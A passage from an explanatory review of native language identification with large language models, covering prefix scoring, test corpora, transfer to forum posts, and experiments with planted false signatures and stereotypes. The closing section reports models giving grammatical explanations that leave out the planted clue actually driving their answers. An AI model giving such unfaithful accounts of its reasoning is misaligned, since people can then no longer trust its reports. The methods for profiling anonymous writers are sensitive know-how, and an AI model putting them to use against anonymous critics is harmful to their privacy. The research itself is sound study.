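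The larger model scored 96.0% on the TOEFL11 test set, which had 900 essays after those by Korean and Telugu speakers were excluded. It scored 92.0% on 450 essays from Write & Improve, a corpus of learners' English, which averaged only 193 words. On BULATS-L1, a set of 270 automatic transcripts of spoken answers in a business English test, it scored 84.1%.

The next table compares these results with the best published accuracy on other NLI tests of English. All the scores for asking a model without training it for the task come from GPT-4 or its successor GPT-4o. The scores for fine-tuning come from GPT-4, except on ICLE-NLI, where Ng and Markov fine-tuned Gemma.

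| Test | Languages | Asking | Prefix scoring | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL11 | 11 | 91.7% | – | 92% |
| TOEFL11 without Korean and Telugu | 9 | 95.1% | 96.0% | – |
| Write & Improve | 9 | 88.9% | 92.0% | – |
| BULATS-L1 transcripts | 6 | 83.3% | 84.1% | – |
| ICLE-NLI | 7 | 95.5% | – | 96.6% |
| FCE | 16 | 39% | – | 83% |

Prefix scoring improved on the earlier records by about 8 essays out of 900, 14 out of 450 and 2 transcripts out of 270. Only the second gain, on Write & Improve, is large enough to be of much interest. More importantly, a model anyone can download now matches or beats the best published results from OpenAI's models on these tests.

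Memorisation of the essays probably does not explain the method's success. The TOEFL11 essays could have been in Llama's training data, but the other two collections were not publicly available when Meta released the models. The score on Write & Improve is therefore better evidence that the method works than the higher score on TOEFL11.

The prefix for written texts didn't give satisfactory results on the speech transcripts, so Uluslu and colleagues reworded it to describe a transcript of a learner's spoken response. Someone applying the method to chat messages or forum posts might also have to change the prefix, and without labelled texts they couldn't check whether the new wording worked.

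The 8-billion-parameter model gained the most from scoring, which roughly doubled its accuracy on full texts. With scoring, it did at least as well on Write & Improve and the transcripts as the 70-billion-parameter model did when asked. For both models, scoring was more accurate than asking at every text length tested.

This comparison probably understates how accurate asking can be. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy with prefix scoring was below the larger model's 96.0%, so half of it is at most about 48%. Nicholls and Alperin got 59.2% by asking the same model, on a harder test with all 11 languages. They gave it the list of languages and repeated the question up to five times. Uluslu and colleagues describe their question as a choice among the candidate languages, but the prompt they print doesn't list them. Masking names may also have lowered their figure. Scoring would still beat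 59.2% by a wide margin, though a smaller one than the paper reports.

### Why scoring can beat asking

When a model names a language, its answer depends partly on how well the essay fits that language and partly on how readily the model produces that answer in general. Bayes' theorem separates the two:

$$p(\ell \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \ell) \times p(\ell)$$

Prefix scoring estimates $p(x \mid \ell)$, the probability of the essay given the language. The factor $p(\ell)$ represents how likely the model is to give an answer before it has read the essay. Suppose that the model in the invented example starts out five times as likely to answer "Japanese" as "Spanish". The evidence favours Spanish by a factor of only 3.3, so the model will answer "Japanese". This bias doesn't affect prefix scoring, because the name of the language is part of the input.

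Models often strongly favor certain languages, as the many wrong answers of "French" and "Chinese" show. In their separate study of edited essays, Uluslu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to answer "Spanish" when a text contained few clues, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus tended to answer "Chinese". They suggest that this is because speakers of those languages wrote much of the learner English in the models' training data.

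Instructions don't reliably stop models from labelling too many texts as native English. Utami and Sasano told two open-weight models not to label scientific abstracts as native English without strong evidence, and gave them a few labelled examples. Both models still predicted American English far too often. On abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Qwen3-14B was right 14.5% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

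Models can also favor an answer because of its place in the list. In the study of edited essays, Uluslu and colleagues posed the task as a multiple-choice question with lettered options, including "Other". They asked it three times with the options in random order and averaged the probabilities the model gave to the letters. This reduces any bias toward option A, but a bias toward a particular language, such as Spanish, would remain.

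Scoring is also closer to what language models learn to do. Most of their training is predicting the next token, and prefix scoring uses hundreds of these predictions. A direct question requires the model to combine all the evidence and express the result in a single word. Small models may be especially bad at that last step, which would fit the larger gap for the 8-billion-parameter version. These explanations are plausible, but Uluslu and colleagues did not test them.

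Prefix scoring could have its own biases. If a model associates one group of learners with poor English, that group's prefix will make any essay full of mistakes more probable. The method also treats all languages equally, which suits a test with 100 essays per language better than a real case, where some first languages are much more common among the possible writers.

Like any closed-set system, the method also fails when the writer's language is not among the candidates. Adding a language is much easier than with a trained classifier, because the user only has to add a prefix that names it. But the model must process the essay once more for each added language, and Uluslu and colleagues caution that the gains may not extend to languages that are scarce in the model's training data.

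### What the methods cost

Uluslu and colleagues report spending $18.82 on computing. They rented one graphics processor for three hours at $5.29 an hour for the larger model, and a cheaper one for five hours at $0.59 an hour for the smaller model. The three collections contain 1,620 texts in total, so each text cost about one cent with the larger model and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. At the same rates, a million texts of similar length would cost about $9,800 with the larger model or $1,800 with the smaller one.

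Asking a commercial model is also cheap. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, to judge whether a person or an AI system had written each document in a large set. This cost $27 per 1,000 documents, which averaged about 750 words. Asking for the writer's first language should cost no more, since it needs only a one-word answer.

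At these prices, money is no longer a serious obstacle to NLI. A police analyst, a bank's fraud team, or a private person who wants to know more about an anonymous critic could run the smaller Llama model on a rented processor. None of them would need labelled essays or a research group. They would need some programming skill for prefix scoring, but only access to a chatbot to ask a direct question. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine also doesn't depend on a company that might refuse the request or keep a record of it.

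Even if the 92.0% accuracy on Write & Improve held for a million texts, 80,000 of the answers would be wrong, however low the price per text. The number would be higher if many of the writers had native languages outside the list.

### The missing scores for current models

The strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4, seem to have no published NLI scores. The best published results without fine-tuning come from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which date from 2023 and 2024. The newest model with a published score is apparently Qwen3.6-Plus, from 2026, but it correctly identified the writer's native language in only 75.6% of the Write & Improve essays, compared with 88.9% for the older GPT-4o.

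Indirect evidence suggests that current frontier models would do better than GPT-4o. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models a sample of 860 documents and asked whether a person or an AI system had written each document's prose, and which had come up with its ideas. GPT-4o got both answers right for 27% of the documents, and the best current models did so for about 91%. Like NLI, that task depends on small features of style, but performance on NLI may not have improved by the same amount.

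Desai and colleagues also asked models to identify who wrote anonymous texts. In one case, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named a scientist who had reviewed a paper for a journal, and its explanation mentioned British spelling with "faintly non-native syntax". The model may therefore be able to detect traces of a second language in expert prose, where obvious mistakes are rare. However, the model did not identify the scientist's first language, and its explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

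A new test on TOEFL11 would not reveal much about these models, because GPT-4 misidentified the writer's native language in only 8% of the essays, which leaves little room for improvement. The FCE scripts would be more informative, since they cover 16 native languages and GPT-4 was wrong about 61% of the scripts when asked directly.

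## TOEFL11 and how far its results carry to other writing

Most published NLI accuracies for English come from TOEFL11, so they measure how well a system identifies the first language of someone taking an English exam. An investigator needs to know how well the same system would do on a forum post or a ransom note.

### The essays

The TOEFL is an English test for people who want to study at universities that teach in English. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the test, designed the TOEFL11 corpus for NLI research. In *TOEFL11*, Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues (2013) explain that they drew on essays from 2006 and 2007 that answered eight questions no longer in use. They included the eleven first languages with at least 1,100 essays whose writers had agreed to research use: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Telugu and Turkish.

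The corpus has 1,100 essays per language. Of these, 100 are in the test set, and researchers use another 100 to adjust their systems before the final test. The essays average 348 words and range from two to 876. Human raters scored them, and the corpus groups the scores into three levels, with 1,330 low, 6,568 medium and 4,202 high essays.

TOEFL11 has no essays by native speakers of Russian, Ukrainian or Persian. This is a serious gap for work on cybercrime, because Russian speakers run many of the best-known ransomware groups. ETS had essays by Russian speakers but released only TOEFL11. *Native Tongues, Lost and Found* (Tetreault, Blanchard and colleagues, 2012) used a private ETS set with 659 essays for each of seven languages, including Russian.

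### Other test collections

The table compares TOEFL11 with four other collections. For Write & Improve, it describes the part that researchers selected for NLI.

| Collection | Size | First languages | Kind of text | Source of the labels | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL11 | 12,100 essays | The 11 listed above | Exam essays | Candidates' own reports | Only eight questions; level of English differs by language |
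| ICLE-NLI | 770 essays | Bulgarian, Chinese, Czech, French, Japanese, Russian, Spanish | Essays by university students | Corpus records | Small; topic often gives away the language |
| Write & Improve 2024 | 450 essays | The TOEFL11 languages without Korean and Telugu | Learners' essays | Corpus records | Small; no essays under 100 words |
| BULATS-L1 | 270 transcripts | Arabic, Chinese, French, Italian, Japanese, Spanish | Spoken answers in a business English test | Speakers' own reports | Speech recognition errors; not public |
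| Reddit-L2 | Over 230 million sentences by about 45,000 users | Mostly European, inferred from 50 countries | Forum posts | Country that users display | Country is not language; topics differ by country |

ICLE-NLI comes from the International Corpus of Learner English, which most researchers used before TOEFL11. The original corpus has faults that make the task too easy. For example, only Chinese speakers wrote about credit cards, so a dollar sign was a strong clue that the writer's native language was Chinese. Some errors in how unusual characters were stored also occurred mainly in the essays of certain language groups.

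Tetreault and colleagues created ICLE-NLI by cleaning up the characters and removing most topics that only speakers of one language had written about. They made an exception for Japanese, because 336 of the 366 essays by Japanese speakers were on such topics. Even in the cleaned version, speakers of only 1.4 languages on average wrote about each topic, while speakers of all 11 languages answered every TOEFL11 question. Ng and Markov's fine-tuned Gemma scored 96.6% on ICLE-NLI, but it may have done so partly by recognising topics.

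Rabinovich and colleagues built the Reddit-L2 collection for their study of synonyms. In *Native Language Identification with User Generated Content*, Goldin, Rabinovich and Wintner (2018) checked its labels using a Reddit thread that invited people to comment in their native language. Of the 572 users they could check, 84% wrote in the language that their country label predicted. The labels are probably slightly more accurate than 84%, because some mismatches occurred when software misidentified the language of a comment.

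Both Russia and Ukraine are well represented in Reddit-L2, which makes it more relevant to cybercrime than TOEFL11. But many Ukrainians grew up speaking Russian, and a country label doesn't distinguish them from those who grew up speaking Ukrainian. None of the tests that researchers have drawn from these five collections include Persian.

### Topic and culture

ETS spread the eight questions across the languages as evenly as its supply of essays allowed, to stop classifiers from succeeding just by recognising the topic. This mostly worked, since the published counts show that a classifier given only the question each essay answered would be right at most 11.4% of the time, compared with 9.1% for guessing. The sixth question is the least balanced, with 157 essays by Spanish speakers and 12 by Italian speakers, so an essay answering it is about 13 times as likely to be by a Spanish speaker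 as by an Italian one.

The level of English is slightly more informative than the topic. A program given only an essay's score level (low, medium or high) could reach 14.0% accuracy. German speakers wrote 673 high-scoring essays and Arabic speakers only 199. Blanchard and colleagues considered balancing the levels too, but decided that differences in quality are a real characteristic of each group's writing. That is reasonable for people applying to universities in those years, but a classifier that associates good English with German may misclassify an Arabic speaker who writes well.

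A classifier can depend heavily on the essay questions even when they are balanced. Tetreault and colleagues trained a classifier on an early version of TOEFL11 and tested it on a private set of 87,502 TOEFL essays, written by speakers of the same 11 languages but answering 76 questions instead of TOEFL11's eight. It was right only 35.4% of the time, while a nearly identical classifier trained and tested within TOEFL11 reached 76.0%. When they trained on the private set and tested on TOEFL11, accuracy was 79.2%.

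The team concluded that training on a large corpus works better than training on a small one. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because their own results suggest that about 11,000 essays are enough for high accuracy when the essays cover all 76 questions. The narrow range of topics in TOEFL11 probably explains much of the difference. The classifier may have learned more about how Turkish speakers write on eight particular topics than about how they write in general.

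Writers can also reveal their native language by mentioning where they live. Malmasi and Dras (2015), in *Large-scale Native Language Identification with Cross-Corpus Evaluation*, compared TOEFL11 with EFCAMDAT, a large collection of student texts from an online English school. Single words carried over from one collection to the other better than any other feature they tried. But the most useful words were mostly names and cultural terms, such as "Saudi" and "Mohammed" for Arabic, "Berlin" and "Munich" for German, and "Tokyo" and "yen" for Japanese. A German speaker who never mentions Germany would not provide these clues, and anyone could add them to mislead an investigator.

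The problem is worse on Reddit, where people choose their own subjects. Nicholls and Alperin found that German users often discussed refugees and the German language, while Turkish users often discussed Islam and history. Goldin and colleagues' classifier picked the right language out of 23 for 74% of the texts using only a list of which popular forums each person had posted in. This could be very useful to an investigator, but it isn't evidence of how a person's first language affects their English.

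### Test essays in the training data

Goswami and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had seen TOEFL11 essays in training, a problem known as data leakage, while Zhang and Salle thought it unlikely. A model that had seen an essay labelled with the writer's first language could give the right answer from memory.

The catalogue entry for the essays, *ETS Corpus of Non-Native Written English* (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, 2014), lists a licence requirement, which supports Zhang and Salle. But the corpus was released in June 2014, so research groups have had copies for more than 12 years, and a single careless upload could have made the essays public.

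Ng and Markov suspected leakage because GPT-4 scored far higher than the open-weight models they tested without fine-tuning. But those models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has since scored 84.0% when asked directly, so model size could explain much of the gap.

Ng and Markov also suspected that LLaMA-3's training data included the ICLE essays. Without fine-tuning, the model identified the writer's native language in 75.8% of them, compared with 56.8% of the TOEFL11 essays. This isn't very strong evidence, because ICLE-NLI has only seven languages to choose from, and Mistral's accuracy was higher on it by almost as much (53.1%, compared with 35.6% on TOEFL11). A better reason for suspicion is that fine-tuning on ICLE-NLI improved LLaMA-3's accuracy by only 2.7 points, while the other four models gained between 14 and 68 points. However, LLaMA-3 had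 less room to improve because its accuracy was already much higher than theirs.

Leakage may have added a few points to some TOEFL11 scores, but it probably doesn't explain most of the models' success. The best evidence for this is the high accuracy that Uluslu and colleagues achieved on Write & Improve, which Llama is unlikely to have seen. The best SVM also reached 88.6% on TOEFL11 after learning only from the training essays, so high accuracy is possible without any memory of the test. Memorising an essay's text without its label would also do little to help a model pick the right language, because with prefix scoring it would make the essay more probable under every candidate language.

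For Reddit-L2, leakage is more plausible because the posts have always been public. Nicholls and Alperin acknowledge that Llama's training data may include some of these posts, and they recommend building a new collection from comments posted after the models were released.

### Equal numbers of speakers

Real groups of writers are rarely as evenly divided by native language as the TOEFL11 test set. Lang-8 is a website where people post texts in a language they are learning and native speakers correct them. Stehwien and Padó report in *Native Language Identification Across Text Types* that a collection of its English posts has 49,904 texts by Japanese speakers and 176 by Turkish speakers. To get a balanced test, they kept only 176 texts for each language.

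Suppose a system recognises 90% of Turkish speakers and mistakes 1% of Spanish speakers for Turkish ones. In a test with 100 of each, it would answer "Turkish" 91 times and be right 90 times. On a forum with 2,000 Spanish speakers and 20 Turkish speakers, the same error rates would lead it to answer "Turkish" 38 times and be wrong 20 times, because there are many more Spanish speakers to misidentify.

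TOEFL11 also contains no native English speakers, so it can't show how often a system would wrongly assign them another first language. An investigator with an anonymous text would often have to determine first whether the writer is a native speaker. Nicholls and Alperin trained Llama 3.1 8B to separate native from non-native writers on Reddit, with 98.7% accuracy on texts of about 1,200 tokens. With only 150 tokens per text, a model trained on Reddit scored 87.6% on Reddit and 75.0% on a set of 100 essays, where guessing would give 50%. Without fine-tuning, the same model did no better than guessing and labelled most texts as non-native.

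### Exam English

TOEFL candidates write alone at a computer in a secure test centre, trying to show how good their English is. All the essays in TOEFL11 argue for an opinion. Someone bargaining over a ransom wants to be understood and paid. They can copy phrases from earlier messages, look up words or ask an AI system to correct the text. They may also write badly on purpose.

Forum posts have shorter sentences than exam essays, averaging about 16 words on Reddit and 24 in TOEFL11 in Nicholls and Alperin's data. Forum users may also know English much better. Rabinovich and colleagues found that the non-native writers in Reddit-L2 scored higher than even the best group of TOEFL candidates on almost all the measures of vocabulary and sentence complexity they used.

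Better English can make a writer's first language harder to identify, but the effect within TOEFL11 is moderate. Tetreault and colleagues' best classifier correctly identified the first language for 82.8% of low-scoring essays, 86.1% of medium ones and 79.8% of high ones. They suggest that medium essays have enough mistakes to be informative but not so many that the sentences are hard to interpret. They also note that the medium level had the most essays, which might explain the higher accuracy there.

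### Results on other writing

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier has learned something general is to train it on one collection and test it on another. Brooke and Hirst (2012) argued for such tests because they doubted the high scores researchers were getting when they both trained and tested on ICLE essays. The next table shows the main results. "Same collection" means that the training and test texts came from the same source, but no text was in both.

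| Trained on | Tested on | Languages | Same collection | New texts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL11 | ICLE essays | 7 | 94% | 79.5% | Stehwien and Padó |
| TOEFL11 | Lang-8 posts | 7 | 94% | 57.7% | Stehwien and Padó |
| TOEFL11 | Scientific papers | 7 | 94% | 49.5% | Stehwien and Padó |
| TOEFL11 | EFCAMDAT | 9 | – | 42.5% | Malmasi and Dras |
| EFCAMDAT | TOEFL11 | 9 | – | 41.8% | Malmasi and Dras |
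| Reddit forums about Europe | Other Reddit forums | 23 | 69.0% | 36.2% | Goldin and colleagues |
| TOEFL11 | Reddit comments | 6 | 90.0% (11 languages) | 78.7% | Nicholls and Alperin |
| Reddit comments | TOEFL11 | 5 | 92.0% | 93.8% | Nicholls and Alperin |

The older classifiers lost a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar text, although they always did much better than guessing. Stehwien and Padó used an SVM with single words and word pairs. It did fairly well on ICLE, another collection of student essays, but misclassified about half of the scientific papers. Malmasi and Dras got the results in the table with single words, including the place names. When they used only grammatical features and function words, accuracy was 28.4% on EFCAMDAT and 33.5% on TOEFL11. The same features had reached 65.0% when the classifier was both trained and tested on EFCAMDAT, even though that test had 11 languages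 instead of nine.

Goldin and colleagues trained a classifier on Reddit forums about Europe and tested it on posts by different users in other parts of Reddit. Although the source of the text hardly changed, accuracy fell by almost half, presumably because people talk less about their own countries outside the forums about Europe. Using only function words, part-of-speech sequences and sentence length, the classifier scored 22.4% on the forums about Europe and 14.9% elsewhere. Guessing among the 23 languages would score 4.3%, so a weak trace of the first language remains.

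Scientific papers can contain useful clues to a writer's native language. When Stehwien and Padó trained on scientific papers instead of TOEFL11, accuracy on other papers rose from 49.5% to 85.7%. Each paper has several thousand words, which should help. But many of the useful features were research topics popular in particular countries, so the 85.7% figure overstates how much the writers' English revealed.

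Combining TOEFL11 with texts of the target kind worked best. Stehwien and Padó used a method that learns features common to both sources and reached 98.9% on ICLE, 90.0% on Lang-8 and 88.4% on the papers. The improvement over training on papers alone was not statistically significant. This approach still needs texts of the target kind whose writers' first languages are known, and there are probably few such ransom notes.

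Nicholls and Alperin's later results are much more encouraging. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TOEFL11 and tested it on Reddit users from Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Turkey and India. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 78.7%, so the model must have learned something from the essays that also applies to informal writing. The smaller 3-billion-parameter model improved from 19.3% to 66.7%.

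The test was easier than inferring a writer's native language from a single comment, because each text combined many comments by the same person, up to about 1,200 tokens. The team also counted either Hindi or Telugu as correct for Indian users, because their flags don't reveal their language. However, the team masked nouns to remove clues about topic and place, which made the test harder and fairer.

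Nicholls and Alperin then trained the 8-billion-parameter model on Reddit comments by speakers of five languages, leaving out India because there were fewer than 100 Indian users. It scored 92.0% on Reddit and 93.8% on TOEFL11. They suggest that exam candidates are easier to classify because they make more mistakes. The results before fine-tuning support this. On the same five languages, the model correctly classified 68.4% of the exam essays but only 48.4% of the Reddit texts, although the Reddit texts were longer.

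Reddit may be the better training source, since it covers far more subjects than TOEFL11's eight exam questions. The higher accuracy in the second direction doesn't prove this, though, because the model had fewer languages to distinguish. Carrying results over to other writing also seems to require a large enough model. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit scored 79.3% on Reddit but only 67.6% on TOEFL11.

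Large language models not trained for the task can't come to depend on eight exam questions in the same way, so Zhang and Salle expected them to be more reliable on unfamiliar writing. So far, the evidence comes mostly from other learners' English, such as the Write & Improve essays. No one seems to have published results on forum posts for GPT-4 or prefix scoring, but Llama's weaker performance on Reddit suggests that both would be less accurate there.

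### Length of the text

Longer texts contain more evidence, but each additional sentence usually helps less than the one before. Zhang and Salle gave GPT-4 only the beginning of each TOEFL11 essay and found that accuracy stopped improving at around 1,250 characters, or about 240 words. Given fewer than 100 characters, GPT models often refused to answer because there was too little evidence. Part of the levelling off may be due to the length of the essays. They average only 1,785 characters, so raising the limit towards 2,000 added no text for many of them.

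Uluslu and colleagues tested texts both in full and cut to between 50 and 250 words. Accuracy often rose steeply between 50 and 150 words and more slowly after that. But for the speech transcripts, which average 472 words, accuracy still rose considerably between 250 words and the full transcript.

On Reddit, Nicholls and Alperin found clear gains from longer texts up to about 1,200 tokens (roughly 900 words), nearly four times the length at which GPT-4's performance levelled off on exam essays. The two studies used different models and languages, but it is plausible that Reddit writing requires more text, since fluent writers leave fewer traces of their native language per sentence. A minimum length based on exam essays is therefore probably too low for people who write English well.

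A ransom note with threats and payment instructions could have 200 words, slightly more than the average Write & Improve essay. If the writer's English is like a learner's, the length alone should not prevent a good guess at the writer's native language. The unfamiliar kind of text and the languages missing from the tests are bigger problems. If the writer is as fluent as the average Reddit user, 200 words may be too few.

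A single forum post is often much shorter. Three average Reddit sentences total just under 50 words, which is at or below the shortest length that Uluslu and colleagues tested. Reaching 900 words would take almost 20 comments of that size. An investigator can often collect that many from one account, but combining them only helps if the same person wrote them all, and members of a criminal group may share an account.

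## Whether models read the grammar or the content

The writer of an essay about growing up in Madrid is probably a Spanish speaker, so a program can label the essay correctly without analysing its English. Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the test data but is not linguistic evidence. Large language models associate Madrid with Spanish before anyone shows them a labelled essay.

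Ordinary tests can't show how much a model relies on an essay's content rather than its grammar, because the two usually point to the same language. A German student who writes about "making my Abitur", the German school-leaving exam, is also likely to make mistakes typical of German speakers. To find out which one a model uses, researchers have to remove one of them or test the model on essays in which they point to different languages.

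### False names and false stereotypes

In a 2025 study, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues altered essays so that the grammar and the content suggested different native languages. They took 440 TOEFL11 essays by native speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish and added a few lines to the end of each. Some essays got a signature with a name and address, such as Giulia Rossi of an English academy in Milan. Others got a cultural stereotype. The Italian one mentioned drinking espresso at the bar and avoiding cappuccino in the afternoon, and the German one praised bottle-return machines and roads without a speed limit. The added lines were in natural English to avoid introducing new mistakes.

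The team tested each essay unchanged, with a signature or stereotype that matched the writer's first language, and with one that pointed to another of the four languages. They instructed the model to act as a forensic linguist, using spelling, word choice and grammar and disregarding names, addresses, institutions, locations and cultural references.

In the second version of the test, software first replaced the names of people, places and organisations with "REDACTED". The third version used a more elaborate procedure with several separate analysts. The table gives the macro F1 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Random guessing among the four languages would score about 25.

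| Lines added to the essay | Direct question | Names masked | Separate analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 96.4 | 73.7 |
| True signature | 100.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |
| True stereotype | 99.8 | 99.9 | 74.0 |
| False signature | 24.6 | 95.6 | 73.2 |
| False stereotype | 31.0 | 28.3 | 73.1 |

When asked directly, the model did almost perfectly with a true clue and very badly with a false one, despite being told to ignore both. It scored 24.6 with the false signature, which looks like guessing. Always following that signature would have given a score of 0, so the model probably still based its answer on the writer's English in some of the essays.

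Kimi-K2, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was just as easy to mislead. Its score fell from 93.9 to 23.0 with a false signature and to 20.1 with a false stereotype. The score of the small Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72.7 to 13.6 with a false signature, but only to 50.5 with a false stereotype. The team suggests that a small model has weaker associations between nationalities and habits. Llama's results with true clues are consistent with this: a true signature raised its score to 97.8, but a true stereotype raised it only to 84.3.

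The results were similar on 400 shorter essays from Write & Improve. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 89.9 on the unchanged texts, 18.8 with a false signature and 23.6 with a false stereotype.

Masking names almost completely reversed the damage from false signatures, but it did not help with stereotypes, because "espresso" and "speed limit" are not names. Masking more words would hide more of these clues, but it would also remove evidence of the writer's first language. Even a name can be evidence if the writer misspells it in a way that reflects that language.

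These results don't show that the models can't read grammar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an essay's grammar favours Spanish over Italian by a factor of 50, and that a signature from Milan is 200 times as common among Italian speakers as among Spanish speakers. Together, they favour Italian by a factor of 4. A reader who analysed the grammar perfectly and used all the evidence would answer "Italian", as the models usually did.

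The experiment does show that the models didn't keep grammar and content apart when told to. An investigator has normally seen the signature already, so in the example they would count the Milan address twice, first as a fact about the email and then as part of the model's supposedly linguistic answer, although the grammar alone pointed to Spanish.

Uluslu, Kew and colleagues mention a possible reason the instruction failed, based on earlier research into how language models work internally. A prominent cue may affect the answer directly, bypassing the slower analysis. An instruction to ignore the cue could then change the model's explanation but not its answer.

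### Separate analysts and a final judge

The team based its own remedy on the practice of forensic linguists, who often mark all the unusual features of a text before they form a view about the author. It splits the work among four prompts to the same model. The first is used to find syntax errors, such as wrong word order or tense, the second to find wrong words, including misspellings and false cognates, and the third to find odd expressions that may be literal translations.

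These three analyst prompts don't mention that the aim is to identify a first language, and they forbid comments on culture. Each produces a list of errors, with the words quoted and a short explanation. The fourth prompt, the judge, chooses a language from the three lists without the essay, so a line about cappuccino should not reach it unless an analyst reports it as an error.

The judge's prompt, as printed in the paper, contradicts this description because it ends with a slot for the text. The description still seems right, because a judge that had seen the false stereotypes would probably have scored much lower than 73.1.

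On the TOEFL11 essays, the score stayed between 73.1 and 74.6 whatever the team added. The added content had more effect on Write & Improve, where the same model scored 62.2 on unchanged essays, 58.3 with a false stereotype and 71.6 with a true one. Some of that content must therefore have influenced the lists of errors, perhaps through the phrases that the analysts quoted. The scores still varied far less than with a direct question, where the same two stereotypes produced 23.6 and 99.9.

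The team also ran the judge with one analyst at a time. It scored 70.9 with the list of odd expressions alone, 62.8 with syntax and 55.5 with wrong words, compared with 73.8 with all three. The expressions may do so well because they contain other kinds of error. For example, a phrase translated word for word often has the wrong word order too. That analyst's prompt was also loosely worded, so the analyst may have reported errors that belonged to the other two.

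The procedure needs a capable model. Kimi-K2 scored 67.9 with it on the unchanged TOEFL11 essays, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored only 38.7, compared with 72.7 when asked directly. Even the 70-billion-parameter model often mistook Italian speakers for Spanish or French speakers, which it rarely did when it could read the essay.

### Replacing the content words

The other approach is to remove the content and test a model on the grammar that remains. Uluslu and Schneider (2025), in *Investigating Linguistic Abilities of LLMs for Native Language Identification*, replaced most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in TOEFL11 essays with letters for their part of speech. They kept punctuation, function words and a few very general verbs. "Make products seem much better!" became "make N seem much J !", where N is a noun and J is an adjective.

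This masking removes far more than names. "Espresso" and "siesta" both become N, so almost no stereotypical content remains. The essays again came from French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| System | Full text | Content words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 64.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 96.5% | 55.2% |
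| Llama 3.1 70B, 16 examples in the prompt | – | 63.5% |
| SVM trained on sequences of tags | – | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | – | 89.2% |

Without examples, the larger model lost 41 percentage points and did much worse than a traditional SVM. Uluslu and Schneider conclude that the model relies heavily on words and content when it has not been trained for the task.

However, replacing "precedent" with J hides a false cognate as well as a possible clue to the topic. Misspellings and most literal translations disappear too, so the 41-point drop reflects the loss of much linguistic evidence as well as content. Uluslu and Schneider suggest that the missing false cognates are one reason the model confused French, Italian and Spanish speakers, often by answering "Italian".

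The strange format must also have made the task harder, since very little text like "make N seem much J !" appears in language models' training data. The smaller model's results support this explanation. Its accuracy rose from the level of guessing to 89.2% after fine-tuning, so the masked essays contained plenty of evidence that it had been unable to use. The larger model also improved with a few examples, though 16 helped hardly more than eight. Uluslu and Schneider didn't fine-tune the larger model, so its accuracy after fine-tuning is unknown.

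The fine-tuned Llama model also correctly identified the native language for 90.3% of 400 essays from another collection, ICLE, by speakers of the same four languages, without any training on that collection. The SVM was correct for only 62.1%. ICLE covers different subjects, so the Llama model must have learned habits of sentence structure that hold beyond TOEFL11's eight questions.

### Which score measures linguistic skill

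Asked directly, Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5 on unchanged essays, while the separate analysts scored about 74. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues think the lower score is the more realistic measure of what such a model can infer from language. The judge had to rely on specific errors, and false clues hardly affected its answers. The researchers also argue that learners' essays often contain names and cultural references that help a model reading the full text. The judge confused Italian with Spanish and French, as one would expect from grammatical evidence, because speakers of these related languages make many of the same mistakes.

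Names, at least, can't explain the gap of more than 20 points. Masking them in the unchanged essays lowered the direct score from 96.5 to 96.4 and raised it from 89.9 to 91.3 on Write & Improve. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues also masked names when they tested prefix scoring, which reached 96.0% accuracy with nine languages instead of four.

Cultural references without names are harder to rule out. The false stereotypes show that such a reference can determine the answer, and masking names doesn't remove it. But the stereotypes were blunt statements about the writer's own habits, and such statements are probably uncommon in exam essays about general questions. No one seems to have counted how many TOEFL11 essays contain anything comparable. That count would do more to settle the question than another test with artificial clues.

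The score of 74 has a different weakness, because the analysts report only errors. The judge receives no information about a writer's correct but characteristic choices, such as a Spanish speaker's preference for "that" over "which", and it receives little evidence when an essay contains few mistakes. The procedure measures how well a model can detect errors, describe them and draw a conclusion from the description, and it may lose evidence at each step.

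The May 2026 study of edited essays suggests that a judge loses a lot of evidence when it sees only lists of errors. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on Write & Improve fell only from 88.9% to 85.1% after human experts had corrected the errors. A judge that saw only lists of errors would have had almost no evidence from the corrected essays. The team masked names but notes that anecdotes about a writer's culture can survive both masking and editing, so part of the 85.1% could still come from content.

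Uluslu and Schneider's fine-tuned model provides the best evidence on this point because it had no access to cultural content. Using only sentence structure, function words and punctuation, it correctly identified the writer's first language from four options 89.2% of the time, so 74% is too low an estimate of what the language in these essays reveals. This result doesn't show how much of that evidence an untrained model uses when it reads the full essay. The untrained model's accuracy from language alone could be anywhere between 74% and 96%, and the existing experiments can't narrow the range much further.

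The 96 figure is a fair guide when the content is honest, as it is in most exam essays. In a criminal case, the author may have planted a name or a remark about home, and asking the model directly could then do worse than guessing. The procedure with separate analysts is safer there, even though it would get about one essay in four wrong under test conditions with only four languages to choose from.

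### The models' explanations

Unlike a table of SVM weights, a language model can explain its answer in ordinary words. An explanation is faithful if it describes what led to the answer. It can be convincing without being faithful, as many were in the false-clue experiment. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues read the models' explanations for their wrong answers and found that they consistently left out the added signature. The models instead gave grammatical reasons, some irrelevant to the essay and others based on rules that don't exist.

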